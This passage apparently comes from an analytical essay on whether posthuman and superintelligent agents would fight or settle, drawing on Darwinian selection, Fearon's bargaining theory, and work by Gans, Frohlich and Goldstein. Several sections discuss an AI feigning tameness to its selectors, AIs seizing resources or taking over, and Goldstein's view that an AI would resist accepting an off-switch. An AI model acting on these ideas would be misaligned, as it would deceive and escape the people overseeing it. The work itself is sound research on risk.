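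The "Darwinian space", an idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, makes the difference more precise. It is an imaginary space with a population at each point, and each dimension is one way a process can resemble textbook natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly success varies with small changes in design, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Many cases lie some distance from the textbook one. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but don't mutate, and empires grow unequally without having offspring.

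AI development, on this account, is also some distance from that corner. Engineers often plan large leaps from old systems to new ones. Developers also borrow from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection somewhat. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this copying between lineages as a reason to expect faster evolution, because artificial code can cross the planet in seconds. Both views can be right, because borrowing spreads a useful trait quickly but leaves the agent that had it first with little lasting advantage over its imitators.

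Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight, especially foresight in deciding which variants survive. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, copy and discard, and they would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a population of feral AI systems competing for computing time and money could become very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated systems need not be safe, because an army could breed them to kill.

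An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need selfish aims to deceive people for this reason, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to the evolutionary argument, but it is less reassuring about posthuman agents in general, which might get their ambitions from elsewhere. Uploads, for example, start out as human minds and might keep human ambitions.

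After a Singularity, agents might control their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligence would submit to natural selection, a bumbling, unguided process, when it could design its own improvements. They think intelligence has been displacing natural selection for some time. In rich countries, people have fewer children, and few of those children die. Humans and the livestock whose breeding they control make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals. Boudry and Friederich tentatively suggest that greater intelligence would continue this trend.

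However, even if each of a thousand agents planned its own line of descendants with perfect foresight, there might be no plan for how much of the world each line would hold. The faster-growing lines could then take over a larger share without anyone having chosen that outcome, as faster-growing bacteria do. A process that is far from textbook natural selection can also be violent, as it was when empires, one of the marginal cases, conquered their neighbours.

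### When the breeders compete

Boudry and Friederich recognise that competing companies may produce a result that none of them intended, but argue that the result depends on what the competition rewards. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

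They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than a reactor and its designers often don't understand how it works. But they point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but the farmers' choices were still not blind.

Nations competing with each other may have no customers or regulators to please. In a summary of the paper for general readers, Boudry (2025) argues that even hostile governments want AI systems that obey them. A government might order killer robots, but not ones that would kill their makers.

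This is a good reason to doubt that competition would make AI systems disobedient, but a much weaker reason to expect peace. Obedient systems do what their owners want, and competition also selects among owners. If a government that breeds its machines for conquest grows faster than one that breeds them for comfort, machines bred for conquest will come to outnumber the rest, even if every machine is obedient. In the industries Boudry and Friederich discuss, competition didn't reward harmful behavior in this way because passengers could take their money elsewhere and public authorities could ground an airline or close a reactor. Posthuman agents with no authority above them would face no such regulation, and those that lived by seizing resources would have no customers to lose.

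The nuclear example may also depend partly on present wealth. Boudry and Friederich report that some analysts think the safety rules have become excessive, and by Assadi's reasoning, rules this strict may last only while competitive pressure is weak.

### Whether goals would stop mattering

Selection on final goals could end even if competition did not. Suppose every capable agent, whatever its final goal, works out that it should grow first and pursue that goal later. An agent that wants to compose music and one that wants to prove theorems would then behave alike while they grew. Goals would no longer correlate with success, so the covariance in Price's equation would be zero. The share of resources held by agents with each goal would stay the same, apart from luck.

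Yudkowsky's 1998 exchange with Leitl contains an early version of this idea. He then believed that all very intelligent minds would arrive at the same goals, a view he later abandoned. He also argued that one strategy could be so much better than the rest that every superintelligence would choose it. He didn't claim to know which strategy, but it might be expanding in all directions at the speed of light or diving into a black hole. If every superintelligence did the same thing equally well, selection would have no differences to act on. This second argument requires agreement only about means, so it doesn't depend on the view he abandoned.

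A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists thinks many people there are too confident that agents' values will stop mattering to competition in this way. The contributor's personal estimate is a more than 30% chance that values will keep affecting competitive success indefinitely. The argument is that an agent that postpones its real aims has to make sure its future self and successors will still have those aims when the time comes. Checking this takes effort, and fear of failure may make the agent slow to copy itself, redesign itself or send copies far away. An agent that is happy for almost any successor to prosper can skip the checks. In human history, some countries founded colonies that later broke away, and a few of those colonies became very influential.

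The size of the effect depends on whether checking delays an agent once or slows its growth permanently. An agent that develops a reliable method before it starts to grow loses a little of its share and then keeps pace. If checking permanently reduces its growth rate by 5%, the loss compounds, and over the 54 doublings between a planet and a galaxy the agent would fall from half of the total to about 13%.

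A digital agent might be able to preserve its goals with little effort when it copies itself, since comparing two files takes little computation. But that comparison can only confirm that nothing has changed, and a growing agent will want to change. Preserving goals would be easier if a mind kept them in a separate component that it could leave alone while improving everything else. The forum contributor doubts that powerful AI systems will be built this way, and notes that the governments most determined to impose uniform values on their citizens have not become the most powerful. The comparison with governments may not apply to AI, because no government has been able to copy its citizens or inspect their minds.

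Not caring what its successors are like can also put an agent at a disadvantage. They may turn out nothing like it, and then its own traits, including that carelessness, do not spread. The contributor therefore expects competition to favour an intermediate degree of stability. Goals would drift slowly and selection would continue to act on them, although the result could still depend on the initial goals.

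Decoupling would also be incomplete if some goals ruled out the best strategy, for instance by forbidding harm to bystanders. It also would not make the growth period less violent. An agent that wanted only to compose music and had no such scruples would trade, expand or attack whenever its most ruthless rival would, because any other policy would leave it with fewer resources for music.

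## The case that competitors would settle without fighting

Even the most ruthless composer has a reason to avoid war, because fighting uses up resources that could have gone into music. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) applies the same reasoning to states. Whatever division of territory two states reach by fighting, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand. An explanation of a war between rational states therefore has to show why they didn't find a deal that both preferred, not just that one side expected to gain more than it lost.

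In the sixth step of the posthuman competition scenario, some agents find that they do better by seizing resources than by buying them, making them or going without. This step leaves out a strong agent's option of accepting payment for not attacking.

### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B dispute resources worth 100. If they fought, A would win with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would spend 10 on the fighting. On average, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A therefore prefers any division that gives it more than 50 to war, and B prefers any division that leaves it more than 30, which means giving A less than 70. Both prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70, and this is the bargaining range. If they split the resources 60 to 40, each ends up 10 better off than it could expect from war.

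If the whole prize is worth 1, the range of shares for A runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs. The width of the range is the sum of those costs. If fighting cost each side only 1 in the example, the range would shrink to between 59 and 61. Cheaper weapons make a deal harder to find, but some deal remains as long as fighting costs anything.

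Fearon's result depends on a few assumptions, including that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The sides may fail to see the range of deals they would both prefer to war, or they may see it but not trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon traces most of the rational case for war to these two problems.

Another assumption is that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks most prizes can be, because the parties can include money or other issues in the deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Matter, energy and computing time are easier to divide than most of the things states have fought over.

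Fearon also assumes that neither side loves risk. He compares a leader who would prefer an even chance of everything to a certain half to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many such leaders have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. Posthuman agents might be less cautious. An agent that needed a whole star system for a single project would see little value in half of one, so it might risk a fight for all of it.

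A lottery could in principle deal with both indivisible prizes and a taste for risk. If A and B drew lots for the whole prize at odds of 60 to 40, each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, and neither would lose the 10 to fighting, so even a risk-seeking agent should prefer the lottery. But the loser would have to hand over everything while its forces were still intact. Powell (2006) therefore treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, since a deal acceptable to both sides exists even when the prize can't be split.

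The argument fails for agents that enjoy fighting or want a rival destroyed for its own sake. If A counted every loss to B as an equal gain to itself, no war could leave both worse off. But this is much stronger opposition than wanting the same matter for different purposes. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples both lose if their fighting destroys the metal.

### Prosperity and satiation

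Agents that want resources without limit can still have a bargaining range, but agents that become satisfied may have an additional reason for peace. In "Growth and Civil War", which Assadi quotes, Ben Garfinkel says that prosperity makes a neighbour a more tempting target but also leaves a potential attacker with less use for what it could take. He argues from empirical evidence that people become satiated quickly enough for the second effect to outweigh the first.

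An agent's willingness to attack depends heavily on how quickly it satiates, as the following example shows. One of two equally rich agents considers attacking the other, which would double its wealth if it won and reduce it to subsistence if it lost. The table gives the chance of winning above which each of two kinds of attacker would prefer attacking to staying at peace. One kind values every doubling of its wealth equally (logarithmic utility), and the other values every unit of wealth equally.

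| Present wealth, as a multiple of subsistence | Values each doubling equally | Values each unit equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50% |

The first agent always gains the same satisfaction from doubling its wealth, but the richer it is, the more satisfaction it loses in defeat, so it becomes steadily more cautious. The second will gamble a vast fortune at slightly better than even odds. The first agent's caution depends on defeat being ruinous. If losing only halved its wealth, it too would attack at anything better than even odds, however rich it was. Prosperity would then promote peace only among agents whose satisfaction levelled off more sharply with wealth than the first agent's does.

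Evidence about humans gives the argument some support. *Civil War*, a review of economics research by Blattman and Miguel, reports that low incomes and slow growth are both robustly linked to civil war. Satiation may not be the reason, since poor countries also often have weak governments, and recruits with few other prospects will fight for little pay. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective well-being and income*, found no income above which more money stopped improving well-being. The relationship in their data was roughly logarithmic, so people are close to the table's first kind of agent, becoming less eager for each additional dollar but never having enough.

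Assadi warns that this depends on human psychology, which may change. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible has as much use for the billionth computer as for the first. If free copying pushed most uploads to subsistence, as Bostrom feared, few agents would be rich enough for the argument to apply to them.

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that diminishing returns create pressure to share. Suppose that, of four equally skilled foragers, two happen to bring back large hauls and two find nothing. One lucky forager gives food she hardly needs to a companion, who survives and feeds her when their luck reverses. The other shares nothing and his companion starves, so when his own luck turns, he has nobody to feed him and dies. Vallstrom expects the same pressure to act on superintelligent AI,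 and suggests that such systems may see no point in colonising whole galaxies.

The experiments he cites have mixed results. In one study, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But when experimenters give people money to split with a stranger who has no say, people offer a smaller share of larger sums, and in some experiments people were more willing to lie when they could gain more by it. So being rich may make people more generous, while a larger prize makes them less so. Both effects could apply after a Singularity, when competitors could be very rich and the prizes very large.

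### A "Rational Peace"

Omohundro's work on AI drives gives a reason to expect advanced agents to want one another's resources. In early 2009, he gave talks on why such agents might still not fight over them. The first, *Co-opetition in Economics, Biology, and AI* (2009), is named for relationships in which the parties cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it. Even a gazelle and its predator, which compete over the gazelle's meat, have a reason to cooperate, because both gain by avoiding a useless chase.

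Omohundro distinguished cooperation that benefits both sides, cooperation out of compassion, and cooperation to avoid "dysergy", his word for an interaction in which both sides lose. The last could be enough for peace between superintelligences, even if they didn't like each other and had nothing to trade. He expected that in a conflict they would compete to be harder to observe and predict, which would drain resources on both sides and so give both a motive to build what he called a "Rational Peace".

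His slides list what this peace might include: proof that each side was keeping it, surveillance with provable limits, disclosure of source code, shared infrastructure that neither side could turn against the other, a constitution, and changes to the agents' own goals. In a second talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), he looked for social contracts that participants could enforce themselves and that would survive malicious members, accidents, collusion and deception.

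Omohundro's example of a contract that nearly enforces itself is the rule of driving on the right. A driver who breaks it alone is likely to crash, so almost everyone obeys, and when Sweden changed sides in 1967, everyone had to switch at the same moment. Peace is harder to maintain because an agent that breaks it by surprise may win. Omohundro's slides therefore include groups that monitor one another and punish both offenders and those who fail to punish them.

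These talks make a good case that superintelligent rivals would want such an arrangement, but give much less detail on how to get one. Omohundro thought people would need AI to design the safeguards, and recognised that they would first have to be able to trust that AI. He also noted that some social contracts go against every member's preferences, so a peace could be stable even if nobody liked it.

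### Cooperation as a way to win

Competitors may cooperate to win as well as to avoid waste. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a December 2025 talk, Millidge (2026) argues that if a few individuals stop fighting one another and form a group, the group becomes far stronger than anyone outside it. On his account, human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats all evolved because they made such groups possible. Competing AIs might develop something similar for the same reason.

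Millidge thinks competitors would settle without fighting only under certain conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any member. They must have something to gain from dealing with each other. They must also remember past dealings, know one another's reputations, and communicate well enough to negotiate.

Agents that remember each other's conduct can make future cooperation depend on it. Suppose two agents each gain 3 a year from peace. If one betrays the other, it gains 5 that year, but from then on each gains only 1 a year. Keeping the peace is worth more than betrayal if they always have a better than even chance of meeting again the next year. AIs could live indefinitely and forget nothing, so Millidge expects them to have better reasons to cooperate than people do. They might also exchange thoughts directly and inspect each other's minds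 for signs of deceit.

This calculation assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. An attacker that destroys its victim with its first strike takes everything and never has to face it again. It is deterred only if other agents remember the attack and are strong enough to respond.

Millidge doubts that AIs would meet all his conditions. Differences in power between them could become very large, although he points out that an AI stronger than any other could still be much weaker than all the others combined. Humans want many things at different times, which gives them plenty to trade, whereas an AI devoted to paperclips and one devoted to staples would have less to offer each other. AIs might also be able to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. People usually can't, so they follow general rules such as not stealing. An AI that could make this calculation might cooperate for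 a very long time without having any such rule.

A commenter on the talk thought that this last possibility didn't require great intelligence. People drop habits as soon as the habits stop being useful, and agents that cooperated only for strategic reasons would turn on their allies just as readily. This is a serious objection to the hope that AIs will be real friends, but it has less force against the prediction of peace, which requires only that betrayal remain unprofitable.

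A greater difficulty is that a group can cooperate internally to fight outsiders more effectively. Millidge's example of successful cooperation is liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together and whose societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Several of those societies also conquered large empires. His argument is a reason to expect peace within coalitions, but peace between coalitions still depends on how much they would lose by fighting and whether they can find a deal.

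### Merged goals and permanent alliances

Agents that could rewrite their own goals might not need to stay separate. Millidge suggests that instead of trading, two AIs could merge into one agent that pursues a combination of their goals. A commenter gave the example of a powerful mind that cares about paperclips and a weaker one, with 1% of the bargaining power, that cares about staples. They could form a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might do better than if they stayed apart. After the merger, no second party would remain to break the agreement.

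The agents would need to choose the terms of such a merger carefully. Suppose the merged mind scored each paperclip at 99 points and each staple at 1, and both took the same amount of metal. It would score highest by making only paperclips, and the staple-lover would get nothing, just as if it had been conquered. The merged mind would split the metal 99 to 1 if it instead scored each doubling of the paperclips at 99 points and each doubling of the staples at 1, or if the agreement fixed each goal's share of the metal. An agent with an unbounded goal should therefore insist on a share of the resources rather than a weight in the scoring.

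Merged minds could also split. Millidge compares the danger to cancer, in which some of a body's cells begin to reproduce for themselves. Distance increases the danger because signals would take minutes to cross a mind spread around a star, and years to cross one that reached the nearest star, so its distant parts would have to think for themselves. If their goals drifted far enough apart, they would again be separate agents with a division to negotiate.

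Bostrom has raised a less drastic possibility, that advanced agents could form permanent, verifiable alliances. Human alliances are neither permanent nor verifiable, because governments change and allies keep secrets from one another. Each member of an ordinary alliance has to consider that its partners may one day use their combined strength against it, which is a reason to hold back resources or even to strike first. If the members could confirm that none of them would ever leave or cheat, they could stop preparing to fight each other. They could also offer outsiders the same terms, though two rival alliances, each completely reliable to its own members, might form instead.

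Verification depends on agents being able to read one another's code. Assadi cautions that AIs resembling scaled-up versions of today's neural networks might find their own code about as hard to read as people find their brains. Even readable code can mislead. A 2015 programming contest invited entrants to sabotage software for checking that a country was really dismantling nuclear warheads, while making the code look innocent to expert reviewers. The winning program passed objects containing very little nuclear material as genuine warheads. Later tools may catch such tricks more often, but the agents writing the code would be cleverer too.

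### Agents too weak to bargain with

Weak agents get less protection from bargaining than the model's general result suggests. Suppose B holds resources worth 100, and A would defeat it with probability 0.999. A would let B keep at most B's expected winnings from a war, 0.1, plus the value of the resources A would use up by fighting. B could therefore keep up to 10.1 if the war would use up 10 of A's resources, but only up to 0.11 if it would use up 0.01. Since B has almost no chance of winning, its protection comes almost entirely from its ability to make A use up resources in an attack.

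At the other end of the range, B may have to accept getting nothing. If fighting would cost B more than 0.1, it would do better to hand over everything than to resist. The model then correctly predicts a settlement without a fight, but B settles under coercion and ends up as poor as if it had lost a war.

B may also need some minimum to stay alive. If it needs 5 and A will leave it no more than 0.11, B would die under any division that A would accept. B then has nothing to lose by fighting, even with one chance in a thousand of winning. A could offer a lottery with the same odds, but that would save A only 0.01, and arranging the lottery might use up more than that.

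Bargaining theory usually ignores the resources needed to negotiate an agreement and check that it is kept. Lake and Wan (2025) compare the theory's starting point to Galileo's ideal vacuum and trace it to the economist Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining, which include perfect information and no transaction costs. Between equals, negotiating takes trivial resources compared with fighting a war. But if one side can destroy the other with almost no effort, negotiating with it and checking that it keeps its word may take more resources than destroying it. A commenter on Millidge's talk observed that cooperation developed among humans of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other animals was not encouraging.

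A weak agent might survive by being useful. A strong agent would have a reason to spare it if the weak agent's work were worth more than anything else the strong agent could do with the same matter and energy. This becomes less likely as technology improves, because the strong agent could take the weak one apart and build a more productive worker from the materials.

A weaker agent might also find allies. Suppose one agent holds 40% of all resources and sixty others hold 1% each. The large agent could easily crush any one of them, but an attack would use up far more of its resources if the other fifty-nine reliably came to the victim's defence. In the model, this increases how much each member of the alliance can keep. The sixty small agents have good reason to join, because each needs the others. An agent a million times smaller than any of them would add another border to defend and almost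 no strength, so the members would have little reason to admit it unless they cared about it for its own sake.

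## The case that they would fight anyway

An agent that has no allies and is too weak to deter an attack keeps only what its stronger neighbours choose to leave it. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models this situation as a "jungle economy", an idea from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In the jungle, an agent can take everything from anyone weaker, whereas in most economic models goods change hands only when both sides agree.

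Gans adds a single AI to a jungle of humans. His first proposition is that the AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than every human and would still gain from another unit of resources when it already held all the rest. He omits the proof as trivial, and most of the result follows from his assumptions that the strong lose nothing by using their strength and that the weak can't combine against them. In the bargaining model, such an AI is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, so the only deal it would accept leaves the humans with nothing.

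In a second version of the model, the AI begins with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. It will keep doing so until it is the strongest agent if each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, and if the resources it takes from weaker humans at each step are enough for the next.

Gans mainly argues that such an AI might choose to stay weak. Suppose it wants to make paperclips and can improve itself only by building specialist AIs. To gain strength, it would have to switch on an AI that specialises in acquiring power. That specialist would soon be stronger than the first AI, and would use everything it could take, including the first AI's resources, to acquire more power. The first AI would therefore have the same problem with the specialist that humans have with AI. If it foresaw this, it would build specialists in research, which couldn't take its resources,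 but none in power. It would then have to get resources by trade, and Gans concludes that the AI could not make humans worse off.

Gans considers whether the maker could give the specialist the goal of serving the maker. He replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished the job, so it would keep gathering power as a precaution. He leaves open whether an AI could become stronger by changing itself while keeping its original goals. Shulman's method of copying a tested mind from a saved state might be one way to do this. If an AI could do it, Gans's argument for restraint fails.

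Restraint is also harder when there are many agents. A paperclip-maker with no rivals gives up some growth by staying weak, but is otherwise safe. One with a thousand rivals could lose everything as soon as any of them built a powerful successor, whether or not that rival kept control of it. Each agent therefore has less to lose by building a successor that it might not be able to control.

### One survivor

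In *The One God Hypothesis, a Post-Singularity Scenario*, Frohlich (2014) makes the most extreme prediction of violence. He suggests that every "transhuman" would do best to eliminate all other life and become the only remaining mind. He calls this speculation, and wrote it to challenge the idea that technology will end scarcity.

He first argues that scarcity comes from physics. Any mind needs an orderly physical structure and energy to run, and the universe has a finite, shrinking supply of both. He then argues that humans tolerate competitors because they need other people to raise them, have children with them and keep them company. Transhumans would have no such needs. They could give themselves any emotion directly, including the satisfactions of friendship, and robots could do their work. They could also remove any guilt about killing. To each transhuman, other minds would then be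 only competitors for the energy needed to sustain its own pleasure.

This argument leaves out the risk of losing. Suppose ten equally strong agents fight until one is left, and the war destroys 20% of all resources. Each has one chance in ten of getting the remaining 80%, so its expected share is 8%. If the ten divide everything equally, each gets 10% for certain. Even an agent that doesn't mind risk does better by sharing, and one that wants to survive does much better. A stronger agent could expect more than 8% from the war, but it could also demand more than 10% in a settlement.

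Frohlich argues that these agents would no longer benefit from having other minds around, but he doesn't show that they would lose any less by fighting. He still has to explain why agents that would all prefer to share can't arrange it. The most plausible explanation is that each expects the others to strike first.

### Why bargains fail

In the earlier example, A and B disputed resources worth 100, A had a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. A would accept anything over 50 and B anything over 30. Now suppose B believes it has a 70% chance of winning. B will insist on more than 60 and A still wants more than 50, so no division of the 100 satisfies both.

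Fearon thinks a disagreement about who would win needs explaining. Two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same odds, and both would gain by sharing what they know and avoiding the war. They may not share it because each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, or a better chance in battle by hiding it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

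War is possible even if both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A knows it has a 60% chance of winning, but thinks war is equally likely to do 5 or 30 worth of damage to B. B will give in to any demand up to 65 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. If A demands 65, it gets 65 for certain. If it demands 90, it has an even chance of getting 90 and an even chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 70. If A is rational and risk-neutral, it will demand 90 and accept a 50% chance of war. B could tell A which damage figure is right, but it would say 5 in either case to get A to demand less.

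To be believed, B has to do something that a more timid agent would avoid, such as mobilising its forces, and this may make war more likely. Fearon adds that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose to show others that it is hard to subdue. An agent with copies or allies elsewhere could have the same motive.

Better reasoning might prevent some wars caused by disagreements about relative strength. If private information about strength often caused wars, leaders should sometimes become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. He suggests that misjudgment may explain more of these disagreements than secrecy does. Posthuman agents might misjudge less often.

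A commitment problem can cause war between agents that know everything about each other. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of a successful attack is dead and can't retaliate.

The same problem arises in the A and B example if striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A wins 80% of the time if it attacks first and 40% of the time if B does. A then needs at least 70 to hold back and B needs at least 50, together more than the 100 available. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which they attacked simultaneously, but neither could rely on the other to respect it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. Even in 1914, European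 leaders believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks even a smaller advantage makes war more likely, because it leaves less room for a deal.

Commitment problems arise over prizes that are themselves a source of strength, as well as over the indivisible prizes that Powell discussed. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Assadi similarly argues that if two sides divide resources 60–40, the side with 60% may use its share to demand the rest. Posthuman agents would have this problem with almost everything they disputed, because matter and energy can be turned into weapons. But Fearon argues that the problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the odds of winning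 abruptly. Matter and energy can be transferred in small amounts, so agents that could adjust their holdings a little at a time might avoid war.

### How unequal growth can start a war

Unequal growth creates a commitment problem even if the faster grower has no wish to fight. Suppose A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 a year forever. Both value each year's yield at 0.9 times that of the year before, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war would destroy 20% of it and leave the winner with 8. B has a 50% chance of winning today, but because A is growing faster, B's chance will be only 10% from next year.

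If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 8 = 4. If it waits, A can give it at most the entire yield, 1, this year. Next year, B could expect only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 from a war, so A will offer it no more than that. Discounted to today, that 0.8 is worth 0.72. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.72 to B, so B attacks.

Both would have been better off splitting the yield equally every year, which is worth 5 to each, than fighting the war, which is worth 4 to each. A can promise B half, but next year A will have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack.

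The result depends on how quickly B declines:

| B's chance of winning from next year | Most that waiting is worth to B | B's better choice (attacking is worth 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.60 | Wait |
| 45% | 4.24 | Wait |
| 40% | 3.88 | Attack |
| 30% | 3.16 | Attack |
| 10% | 1.72 | Attack |

A can prevent the war as long as B's chance of winning falls no lower than about 42% in the first year. If it falls further, even the prize's whole yield is too little to make up for what B loses by waiting. War also requires B to be fairly strong at the start. If its chance today were 20%, attacking would be worth only 1.6, so it would wait and accept its decline.

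The two agents that grew at 5% and 4% a year would be in little danger of war. If an agent's chance of winning equals its share of their combined holdings, the slower one's chance falls by at most a quarter of a percentage point a year, and the faster one can always offer it enough to keep the peace. Two groups of uploads that double every 10 and 12.5 days would be in more danger, because the slower group's chance would fall from 50% to 42% in less than a month. But if minds that think very fast also regard a month as a long time, they would value a month's yield more, and it would do more to keep the peace.

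Growth of the fittest could therefore lead to violence. An agent that is about to fall far behind has a reason to attack while it still can, and a fast grower that expects this has a reason to attack first. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power in 1914 made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause it by itself. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of a similar war over advanced AI, mainly because of commitment problems.

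### Whether technology could make promises reliable

A could also avoid the war by giving up some of its advantage. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it. This works less well when there are many agents, because one that slows its growth to reassure one neighbour falls behind all the others.

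The alternative is to make promises that agents can't break. In the example, B would wait if A gave it this year's yield and could guarantee it slightly more than a third of the yield in every later year. But A would gain about 2.5 by breaking this promise next year. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing environmental treaties should deposit large sums in escrow, where a third party would withhold the money from any country that broke the treaty. A deposit worth more than 2.5 to A would solve B's problem, provided that A couldn't seize it. By next year A would have a 90% chance of beating B, so the deposit would need a stronger guardian than B. Cryptographic escrow services need no such guardian, but they can hold only digital goods, and at present they mostly serve criminals, for example in ransomware payments.

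Another idea is a "treaty bot", a robot that the two sides build together to enforce their agreement. Each side has to be sure that the other hasn't tampered with it. Assadi's counterexample is the program that won the 2015 Underhanded C Contest. It accepted fake warheads as real by secretly changing how many bytes of data it compared. Assadi notes that the trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does, but such proofs can't stop the two sides from misunderstanding what they have proved.

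Private information might be easier to deal with. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country might use something similar to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without revealing where they are. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that two AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only the facts needed to reach a bargain. The AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

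In an essay from the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), Clifton gives several reasons why AIs might fight even though they could in principle inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. They may become able to start wars before they can do either. An AI that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind one that doesn't. Some facts may also be too complicated to disclose. If others can learn how willing a civilisation is to fight only by simulating it in detail, checking its claims could take an enormous amount of computation.

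Greater power to make commitments could even cause wars. Suppose two agents, neither knowing what the other has done, each bind themselves to fight unless they get at least 60% of a prize. Both commitments are credible, but they can't both be satisfied, so war is certain. Clifton suggests that agents could also commit to a second round of bargaining if their first demands clash. This helps only if both have done so, and their second-round demands may clash as well.

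Some agents might not see war as a loss. Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely, but milder spite makes agents less averse to fighting, and selection can favour it. If success depends on doing better than an opponent, an agent can gain by harming the opponent even when it loses something itself. This is a real danger when two agents compete for shares of a fixed total. The danger is much smaller with a thousand competitors, because an agent that ruins one rival bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with 998 others.

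### Wars between AIs and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours. He concludes that the standard causes of war would be unusually strong.

Humans and AIs would find it hard to agree on who would win a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test reveals little about its chances in a war, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Humans might also be overconfident and see AIs as tools rather than as parties to bargain with. AIs would also keep getting stronger. Goldstein points out that AI abilities sometimes appear suddenly and that AIs may help improve themselves. Sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous kind because the two sides have no time to adjust their bargain.

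A right to self-improvement would be particularly hard to negotiate. Granting it would make humans weaker relative to the AI, and limiting the right would only reduce how much weaker they became. An off-switch would be hard to negotiate for the same reason, since an AI that accepted one would give up much of its power to bargain later.

Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. He illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can use obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. AIs might have no civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres might stand in the middle of human cities.

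He proposes better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and more trade between humans and AIs. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect.

Goldstein's analysis applies only partly to posthuman agents. Two AIs of similar design might find it easier to judge each other's strength and recognise the same limits, though an upload and an artificial mind might not. The argument about shifting power applies more widely, since it requires only that some agents gain strength quickly. Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than humans, because bargaining models explain little about conflicts that one-sided. Gans's jungle model fits those cases better.

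### Experiments with language models

Nobody can run experiments on posthuman agents, but researchers have put current language models into small simulated worlds where they can share, trade or attack. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a grid where moving uses energy and agents die when they run out. The agents' instructions listed the available actions, including killing another agent for its energy, but gave them no goal.

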